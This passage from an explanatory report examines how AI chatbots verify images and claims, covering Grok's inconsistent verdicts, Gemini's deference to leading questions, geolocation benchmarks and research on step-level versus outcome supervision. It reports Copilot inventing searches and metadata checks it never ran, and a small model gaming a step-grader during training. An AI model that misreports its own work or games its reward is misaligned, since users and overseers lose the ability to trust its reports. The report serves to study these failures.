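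A low score for a picture that has passed through several apps is therefore weak evidence that it is authentic. A high score is also hard to use, because it does not show which features of the picture produced it. The specialists who doubted the Borhan Street video pointed to particular parts of the frame. Others could examine those parts and disagree, whereas a score of "87% AI" would have given them nothing specific to examine.

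### One video, 312 answers

A chatbot can give a different answer when asked again about the same picture. In June 2025 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, collected Grok's posts on X from the first days of an earlier war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* is based on about 130,000 posts about the conflict, nearly half of which concerned verification or misinformation.

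One AI-generated video, supposedly of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. It also identified the airport as one in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, in some cases citing text that was not in the video.

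About two-thirds of the replies before the note did not endorse the fake video. But a user who asked once and got a reply endorsing it would not know that someone else might be told the opposite. Asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement. The replies improved after the note appeared, and Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, but some replies still called the footage real.

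A second fake showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok cited real reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to support its wrong verdict. The reports were accurate, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel, but they were not evidence that this video showed the result. Investigators on Borhan Street faced the same gap between evidence for an event and evidence for a recording of it. The problem is worse with breaking news, because a search finds plenty of reports that such things are happening but nothing yet about the particular clip.

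Grok was much more consistent about a written claim from the same days, that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies, and all of them said that Grok could not verify the claim. That was the right answer, because there was no reliable information to find.

The mistakes with footage continued in 2026. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checkers Factnameh, reports that when users asked Grok about videos from the bombed school in Minab, it replied that they showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also said that pictures of the victims' graves were from Jakarta. It told a user who asked in English that an AI-generated video of falling missiles showed Iranian strikes on Israel, and told a user who asked in Arabic that the same video was from Gaza. These are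 selected failures, and ASL19's review of the same war, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), notes that Grok also gave accurate answers and cited professional fact-checkers for them.

### How the question changes the answer

WITNESS, the human rights group that studied the Borhan Street video, tried to provoke such shifts. In one test, described in its article for the Reuters Institute, it showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified the photograph correctly when asked neutrally. WITNESS then said it had read that the photo was from the Los Angeles fires and asked Gemini to confirm this. Gemini described the picture as a well-known photograph of a fire in Los Angeles.

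Altering the picture had a similar effect. WITNESS used AI to add an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a photograph of rescuers after the floods in Spain. Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco, after the 2023 earthquake. Another altered picture showed a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, intact and with a timestamp of 15 October 2025, although the centre had burned down that July. Gemini cited the shadows and the activity in the street as support for the false timestamp. It was able to find information about the fire, but mentioned it only when WITNESS asked whether the photo showed the building as it looked now.

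WITNESS chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so they don't measure how often it does. They date from late 2025, and some later attempts gave better answers. But newer research on text has found a related weakness. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models objected to a false statement less often when it was part of a request for information than when a user asked them to verify it. They also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. When they did correct it, they often mixed agreement with disagreement, so a reader could miss the correction.

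Chatbots are therefore less likely to correct people who believe a false caption and ask for more detail about "this photo of the LA fires" than people who doubt the caption. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, advised Factnameh's readers to ask narrower questions about what is visible, such as what the signs say or which details are too blurred to identify. Readers can check the answers against the picture.

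### A true photograph that Grok discredited

In most of these cases, a chatbot lent credibility to something false. A wrong verdict can also discredit something real, as happened with a photograph that Abdel Kareem Hana took for the Associated Press in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. It shows a distraught girl in a crowd trying to get food, and newspapers around the world printed it on their front pages.

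The next day an account on X posted the picture with a correct description, and the post drew more than five million views. When users asked Grok about the picture, it replied that the girl was a Yazidi fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, according to *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, a fact-check by Dirga (2025) for the Australian news agency AAP. One reply credited Rodi Said, a real Reuters photographer, and dated the picture to 11 August. Another called the original post a misattribution that spread misinformation. People then repeated the claim on X and Facebook, citing Grok's answers as evidence.

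Because Grok had named a photographer, AAP could look up Said's pictures from 2014. They include one of a girl of similar age and appearance, but none matches the Gaza photograph. AAP also found other pictures of the girl in the Gaza photograph in the Associated Press sequence from 26 July. Either search would have exposed the mistake, but probably few of the people who shared the answer tried one.

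After other users objected, Grok corrected its answer on 28 July, stating that the photograph was genuine and current. The next day, its replies again described the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq.

AAP published its article on 5 August, ten days after Hana took the picture. By then, people who wanted to deny the hunger in Gaza had been able to use the verdict for more than a week. The false answer was also more convincing than a plain "fake" would have been, because it gave the picture a different origin, with a date, a place and an agency.

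### Finding the place

Chatbots have done better at suggesting where a picture might have been taken. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests, giving 20 language models 25 of its staff's own holiday photos. It compared the results with those of Google Lens, a standard tool for finding where a picture comes from. The photos came from every continent, and some had no signs or recognisable buildings. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did best. A few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, and the other models did worse. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) describes the ChatGPT models' lead over Lens as small.

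Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with newer models and 20 of the photos, leaving out five it had since published. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, with 10 for an exact neighbourhood, trail or landmark. Google's AI Mode came first, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's article. It was the only model to identify the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a picture of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 did clearly worse than the older o4-mini-high and put the same beach in France. Most of the models also made something up at least once.

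The Tow Center set a different task, so its results do not contradict these. It asked chatbots to find the published origin of photographs, whereas Bellingcat used unpublished holiday photos. A reverse image search could not find the originals of Bellingcat's photos, which gave an advantage to models that had learned what road signs, plants and roofs look like around the world. Footage of an explosion posted a minute after filming also has no earlier copy to find, but a chatbot can suggest a location that an investigator can check against satellite images.

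Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the improvement since 2023 to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, but added that with either "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they performed better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data, where many of the wars and disasters that people ask about happen.

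### Written claims, old and new

The large comparisons between chatbots and professional fact-checkers mostly cover written claims, since few people who tag Grok ask whether an image is real. In the sample of 188 posts mentioned earlier, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. But in an earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which used 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the bot run by the AI search company Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

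The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, so at least one had to be wrong. Most of the remaining differences were milder, such as "true" against "mixed". Wack and Warren found more agreement when they gave Perplexity's search-based model 600 of the requests that Grok had answered. When that model reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. However, two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they find the same web pages.

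Chatbots do worse when they have to reproduce a fact-checker's exact rating. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the model's scores on the six labels. A model scores well on a label if it is usually right when it uses the label and applies it to most of the claims that deserve it. A perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average, and web search helped moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

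Models score lower on a six-point scale than they would on a simpler question, because "False" counts as an error if PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire". GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy in earlier research, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, that merged the labels into true and false. The models in the new study also date from early 2025 or before.

The scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, with GPT-4o going from 0.27 to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to pick out the right summary and copy the rating. Supplying summaries is useful if somebody has already checked the claim, which fits Full Fact's experience that several chatbots corrected themselves once an article existed. The higher scores are little evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked. Stanford's *AI Chatbots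 Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, warns that results on breaking news could be worse still.

AI can also do well on new claims if it has to write out its evidence. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system that searches the web and X and then drafts Community Notes. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of differing political views rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, as did the subset of people who had rated every note on a post. The ratings measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a well-written note can be wrong. But the system had to give readers context they could assess, which most of Grok's replies don't do.

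### Newer models and the evidence they give

Much of this evidence comes from models that their makers have since replaced. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests more recent models on whether the situation in a picture has factual support. Some pictures came from the web and others were made for the test. A machine-made picture of a real event counted as supported. The test set had 377 supported images and 1,150 refuted ones.

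The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of a model's success rates on supported and refuted images. A model that always answered "refuted" would score 50%. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 75.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 72.2%. The older GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%, so performance has clearly improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in Full Fact's trial, scored only 62.6% because it rejected more than 70% of the supported images.

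The researchers also gave some of the models tools for searching the web, running reverse image searches, reading pages and comparing pictures. With these tools, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 16% of the supported images and wrongly accepted 28% of the refuted ones. The reliability of its "refuted" verdicts therefore depends on how many of the pictures people ask about are false. If half were false, about four in five of those verdicts would be right. If one in ten were false, only one in three would be right, because the model would reject more genuine pictures than false ones.

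Wang and colleagues also judged whether each explanation contained enough evidence for its verdict, by a strict standard.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image only | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Sufficient evidence, image only | Sufficient evidence, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
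| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |

The tools changed the verdicts only slightly but greatly improved the evidence. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 judged 74% of the pictures correctly but gave sufficient evidence for fewer than 4%, so at least 70% of its answers were correct but lacked the evidence a reader would need to check them. With tools, the share of such answers fell but was still about a quarter or more. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the most accurate verdicts of the four, but GPT-5.5 more often supported its answers properly, so someone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick the one whose answers are harder to check.

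## What does research on supervising steps instead of answers show?

Training that rewards only the verdict does not discourage correct answers without evidence, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful check. Since 2022, researchers have compared this approach with training that rewards the steps. Nearly all of this work is on mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

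### Two training signals

Suppose a model writes a solution in n steps that ends with the answer a, and the correct answer is a*. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution one reward, R:

R = 1 if a = a*, and R = 0 otherwise

Process supervision rewards each step and adds up the rewards:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step and rₙ is the reward for the last. In the simplest version, each reward is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give a more general sum with a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. With either sum, training adjusts the model so that solutions with high rewards become more likely.

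People cannot mark millions of solutions by hand, so developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the marks. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two main kinds. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the whole solution. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. Developers can use either kind to train the model that writes the solutions, or to pick the best of several of its solutions.

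### A chain of five steps

The investigator's check of the Graz photograph had five steps. An AI system might write chains of the same length, in which a correct verdict requires every step to be right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that a whole chain is sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one chain in four contains a mistake.

When the verdict is wrong, outcome supervision gives the whole chain a single score of zero, which doesn't show whether the system misread the concert poster or matched the wrong church tower. About 90% of flawed chains have exactly one bad step, and a reader who checks two of the five steps at random has a 40% chance of finding it. If both steps are sound, the probability that the whole chain is sound rises only to 86%, because three steps remain unchecked.

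Adding up step rewards has a different weakness. A five-step chain with one fatal mistake still earns four points out of five. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the more extreme case of a process with 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time. Emadi also examined 50 chains that a language model wrote for school maths problems. In 16% of them, the step score was at least 0.8 out of 1 but the answer was wrong.

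Real fact-checks are messier than this model. The poster and the weather record both support the date in Graz, so the verdict could still hold without one of them. But a forged original file could invalidate several steps at once, so errors are not always independent.

### Ought's argument

Accuracy is only one reason to supervise steps. *The spectrum* (2022), a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the non-profit research lab Ought, places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. A process-based system divides a task into steps that people can understand and supervise. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for its final results. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from the returns on past decisions and choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would learn to choose actions that look good beforehand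 to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

Ought gives a short-term and a long-term reason to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. In the short term, many tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, have no outcomes to learn from. In the long term, powerful systems optimised for a measure of success may game it, possibly with catastrophic results. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky later took up the idea, which he credited mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

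Both reasons apply to fact-checking. On the morning the Graz photograph spreads, nobody has a confirmed answer to grade verdicts against. And if developers rewarded a chatbot for users' satisfaction with its verdicts, it could score well by confirming what users already believed.

Supervising steps is difficult mainly because the supervisor has to recognise a good step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of computer chip design in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Developers can train a system to lay out chips by measuring the power and area each layout uses, but judging the system's individual decisions takes detailed expert knowledge.

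### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For the outcome-based version, the model wrote many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer. For the process-based version, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people.

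They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *correct* answers whose reasoning contains at least one mistake, which human annotators estimated from 200 correctly answered problems per model. The table's last column combines the two measures to estimate how often a model reached the right answer through sound reasoning.

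| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Correct answers with bad reasoning | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | about 61% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | about 69% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | about 73% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | about 81% |
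| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | about 83% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same share of right answers, but the outcome-trained model reached far more of them through bad reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It correctly found six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. The estimates of bad reasoning are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. For the first row, the figure is 7.9% counting only errors that both annotators found, and 31.7% counting errors that at least one found.

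The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

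Reward models also helped decide when a model should not answer. When the process-based model skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its share of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A fact-checking system could similarly answer "unverified" when it has little support for a verdict.

Outcome training needed only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution, so it is the more practical choice when only the answer matters. Uesato and colleagues mention question answering as a case where the reasoning matters too, because users can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

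### 800,000 labelled steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. A single model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. The researchers used the two kinds of supervision only to train graders, and tested each grader by having it choose among many solutions to the same problem.

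To train the process reward model, people marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. These labels show where a wrong solution first fails, while an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake. The researchers mostly selected wrong solutions that their current grader rated highly, because each contained an error the grader had missed. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To score a whole solution, the grader multiplied its probabilities for the individual steps, the same calculation as 0.95⁵ in the five-step example.

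The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers also tested the graders on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths. There, the process reward model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%, while taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. On the calculus questions, the outcome reward model scored 68.9%, lower than the 80% from taking the most common answer.

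The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, fairer test. They trained small graders on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Graders trained on step labels again did better than those trained on outcome labels. Checking only final answers also gave full marks to solutions that reached the right answer through a mistake. Outcome labels worked better when they came from the large grader, because it could detect many of these solutions.

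In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Their percentages therefore do not show how often the chosen solution contained bad reasoning, which the DeepMind study measured as trace error. They attribute the apparent conflict over final answers to the amount of data. In their account, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels do better as their number grows. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggests that process supervision could be "both more performant and more aligned" if the results extend beyond maths, but adds that nobody knows how far they do.

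### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

The 2023 result made detailed human labels look necessary for a good step checker. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained one without them. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a problem and somebody else's solution, writes out its thoughts, marks each step as right or wrong, and finally judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this last judgement:

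reward = 1 if the overall judgement is correct, and 0 otherwise

The model gets no direct reward for its step marks. But when it identifies a faulty step while thinking, its overall judgement is more likely to be right, so training reinforces careful checking.

Fan and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. A model with 4 billion parameters improved its F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on about 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training, while OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. A grader trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released scored only 56.5, but it used an older base model, so the gap doesn't fairly compare the two kinds of label. Still, TIPS shows that a strong step checker for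 maths can learn from outcomes alone.

An inequality in the paper helps to explain when this should work:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the checker's written reasoning, Y records which steps are correct, D is whether the whole solution is correct, and R is what the model has worked out before it starts to write. The left side measures how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. The right side starts with H(D | R), the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything. It subtracts h(Pₑ), the uncertainty that comes with the model's error rate on outcomes, and H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if somebody knew which steps were correct.

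In maths the last term is small, since correct steps almost always lead to a correct answer. The guarantee is weaker when a model can guess the outcome without checking the steps. Fan and colleagues may have seen this shortcut in a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its overall judgements improved quickly, while its step checking peaked early and then got worse.

Shortcuts are a serious risk in political fact-checking. A model that put every PolitiFact claim below "Mostly True" would be right 89% of the time without checking anything. Developers would need a more balanced set of claims before rewarding correct verdicts could encourage a model to examine evidence.

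### When a model trains against a step-grader

A grader that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still be a poor source of rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied this with GRPO, a popular training method in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. With outcome rewards, the model learns nothing from a problem if every solution fails. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every solution failed on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

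Step scores could help here, since one failed solution may go wrong much later than another. The simplest approach is to multiply a solution's step scores and use the result as its reward instead of checking the answer. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 31.2% of problems correctly, compared with 71.1% after ordinary outcome training. A 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well with step scores (92.0%) as with outcome training (92.3%).

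The small model had learned to write solutions that the grader scored highly. In one example, it divided a geometry problem into numbered steps with plausible formulas, but made a basic error and got the wrong answer. A second grader, which wasn't used in training, gave the model's solutions an average score of 0.03, whereas the training grader gave them 0.51.

VeriGate uses outcome rewards when some solutions to a problem succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when all of them fail, and compares steps within the group so that raising every score by the same amount doesn't increase the reward. The small model trained this way scored 72.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than with outcome training alone. The gain was larger on AMC, a set of competition problems, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Agrawal and colleagues tested only maths and acknowledge that a biased grader can still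 mislead the model on the hardest problems.

Process supervision beat outcome supervision when Lightman and colleagues used graders to choose among solutions, but it did much worse when a small model was trained directly against an imperfect step-grader. In fact-checking, a similar failure might produce verification chains that look thorough, with coordinates, dates and named outlets, but are wrong. ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire looked like this, although nobody has shown that this kind of training caused it.

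VeriGate also relies on a trustworthy answer key. Fact-checking has a less reliable one, because professional fact-checkers often disagree about verdicts. A developer who treated those verdicts as decisive would sometimes penalise a sound chain because a professional had read the claim differently.

### Where inspection pays

Emadi approaches the question through the theory of factory inspection. When a product fails its final test after many stages of manufacture, the failure contains less information about an early stage than about a late one, because everything in between has blurred the traces. Long chains of reasoning have the same problem. The paper bounds the signal about step t that reaches the final outcome:

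signal at the end ≤ η^(H − t) × Δ²

H is the number of steps in the chain, so H − t steps come after step t. Δ² measures the immediate effect of step t being good rather than bad, and η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that effect that can survive each later step. The number of examples needed to learn about a step from outcomes therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end. With Δ² at 0.1 and a million examples, the quality of a step can be learned from outcomes up to about 110 steps from the end if η is 0.9, but only up to about 32 if η is 0.7.

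If every step blurs the signal equally, it is best to space checks evenly. Four checks in a chain of 100 steps would leave no stretch longer than 20. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with checks bunched together or placed at random. If some steps blur the signal more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps.

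In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the chain. Their proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi replies that this condition fails in long processes where any step can go wrong, because the coverage needed grows exponentially with length. Both results can be true, and which one applies depends on the task.

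A fact-check with five steps is short by these standards. Even if η is 0.7, up to a quarter of the signal about the first step can reach the end. Given thousands of past chains with known verdicts, a developer might discover that a system often fails at geolocation. But this would not help a reader who wants to know what went wrong in a single verdict. That reader has to inspect the steps, preferably starting with those most likely to be wrong and to have changed the verdict. Even spacing is of little use for this because it is designed for learning from many chains.

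The idea of blurring is still useful. If a system matches the flood photograph to the wrong Austrian town, but Monday's storm crossed the whole region, the weather record will fit that town too, and the rest of the chain will look much as it would if the match were right. So it makes sense to check the location before relying on evidence that would fit several places.

### From maths steps to factual steps

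A mathematician can judge whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the previous line by reading the two lines. But if a step claims that the fire brigade's log lists two flooded streets, a grader that reads only the chain can tell whether the claim sounds plausible and fits the other steps, but not whether the log exists. A grader that can open web pages can find the log and confirm what it lists, though the log may still be incomplete or forged.

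Step-level grading can work on factual text when there is a fixed record to compare it with. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a reward model that scores each statement in an AI-written medical note. In one example, it scored a hallucinated statement that the patient would start taking ibuprofen at 0.0067 out of 1. This kind of grading requires checking only whether the note matches the consultation, not whether what the patient reported was true. Fact-checkers often have to settle that second kind of question.

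A program can check some factual steps without a learned grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed, from a program that checks a step against a fixed rule. In a fact-check, a program could confirm that a link opens, that a quoted sentence appears on the archived page, or that the sun's position matches the stated time.

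In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks help a model answer questions about financial documents. They did not train the model. One version of the system had a single attempt, while the other planned its search and submitted drafts to a checker. The checker could not see the correct answer, but it examined whether the cited passages existed, whether the numbers came from them, and whether the arithmetic, units, company and period were right. With the largest budget, the version with the checker got about 44% of 1,000 questions right, compared with about 40% for the single-attempt version. With a budget of only 1,000 tokens, it got 0.1% right, compared with 18%, because planning left no room for an answer. Even at its best, the checked version got more than half of the questions wrong, although the documents themselves were not in dispute.

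Some of the TIPS results are closer to fact-checking. Fan and colleagues also trained models to find the first mistake made by AI agents, which search and use tools over several steps. Two of their tests involve research. HotPotQA has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has varied assistant tasks that often require web searches. The table shows how often each model found the first mistake.

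| Model | HotPotQA, before and after training | GAIA, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2% → 58.0% | 35.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4% → 61.2% | 33.6% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56.8% → 53.6% | 31.6% → 48.8% |

The gains were mostly smaller than in maths, and one model got worse on HotPotQA. Even after training, all three models missed the first mistake in more than half of the GAIA tasks. The models check research agents, so these results do not show whether rewarding individual steps would make the agents more accurate.

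Fan and colleagues think the gains were smaller because an agent can fail without taking a clearly wrong step. It may skip a necessary search, stop with too little evidence or pursue something unproductive. GPT-5 made this kind of mistake when it rejected the Reuters photograph from Gaza. Its report of the search may have been accurate, but the search was too weak to support the conclusion. A grader would have to know what a better search would have found to catch this.

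Labels for factual steps would also take more work to produce. The annotators in the DeepMind study had a reference solution, and OpenAI's labellers knew the correct final answer. In Ought's own follow-up on science questions, *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), the developers who checked individual steps also always had the correct answer. Someone labelling a check of a new claim would have to open every source, compare the pictures and sometimes phone the fire brigade, which is most of the work of the fact-check. Labels can also go out of date when a page changes or officials revise a figure, as they did with the death toll in Minab.

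To find out why a fact-checking system fails, a developer needs to measure its separate jobs separately. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves that no single score can diagnose a system that retrieves documents and then works on them in several stages, and that diagnosis takes at least as many independent measures as there are stages. A system that searches, reads what it finds and then reaches a verdict therefore needs at least three. The share of correct verdicts could be one of them, but it would not show whether an incorrect verdict of "false" came from a missed source, a misread page or a bad inference.

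## Do the steps an AI reports match the steps it took?

To tell whether a wrong verdict came from a missed source or a misread page, a developer needs a record of what the system did. A chatbot with search tools can leave three such records, and they can contradict one another.

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about the Graz photograph: "Genuine. I ran a reverse image search, found no older copy, and matched the pharmacy sign to street-level photos." The model writes this explanation for the user. Before that, it wrote a chain of thought, which might contain only the observations that the caption mentions Graz and the street looks Austrian. The software that runs the model's searches keeps a separate log, which can store every request with its time and results. In this invented case, the log contains one text search for "Graz flood" and no image search.

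| Record | Written by | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The model, for the user | What the system told the user | Whether any of it happened |
| Chain of thought | The model, before it answers | What the model wrote on the way to its answer | Whether that text determined the answer, and what it omits |
| Log | Software outside the model | Which searches ran, when, and what they returned | How the model used the results |

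Only the log can prove that a step did not happen. If the logging software records every tool call and the model cannot edit the file, a log with no image search proves that the model did not run one, even if it reported doing so. But a log that shows the model opened the fire brigade's page does not show that the page influenced the verdict.

The chain of thought is closer to the decision, because the model computes its answer partly from the text it has just written. But the answer also depends on the question, the picture and everything the model learned in training, so it can write out one argument and answer for another reason. Developers often hide the full chain from users because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

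### A T-shirt in Valencia and a cathedral in Moscow

In the Tow Center's 2025 test, only 5% of answers were fully correct. Two of the wrong answers show how much it matters what record a reader gets.

In October 2024 Alberto Saiz took a photograph for the Associated Press of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) describes how Grok's Deep Research mode handled the picture. Grok picked up a car's licence plate, the architecture and the flood water, but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and chose Italy because the other clues pointed to Europe. Perplexity's Pro Search started from similar clues, inferred from the plate that the car was registered in Spain, and found the right place, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs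 for which it found all three.

A reader of Grok's steps can find the mistake without knowing where the picture comes from, because wearing a shirt from a place doesn't mean someone is there. It is harder to know whether Grok used those steps to reach its answer. The steps fit the answer, since nothing else in the description suggests Venice, but a proper test would be to blur the lettering on the shirt and ask again.

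Microsoft's Copilot gave a much more impressive account of how it checked a photograph from the earthquake in Myanmar. It reported that it had extracted the camera's metadata, run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, analysed shadows with a Bellingcat tool, and looked up the photo credit in US Copyright Office records. It wrongly concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

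Copilot had invented these checks. The Tow Center had uploaded a screenshot, which contained no camera metadata. Someone who knew that, or who ran one of the image searches, could have quickly exposed the answer, but readers have little reason to try when a long list of methods all agree. Readers could find Grok's error by reading its steps, because it had drawn a bad inference from a real detail in the picture. Reading Copilot's steps more carefully would not have helped, because they were claims about its own actions, but a reader could have checked them against a log and found the searches missing.

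### The right country with the wrong reasons

Both of those answers were wrong. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model names the right place but gives poor reasons for it. The study used GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Three elite players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 scenes. Each wrote a chain for the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

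The researchers then asked vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to guess the country and city and list their evidence. A separate language model compared each list with an expert's:

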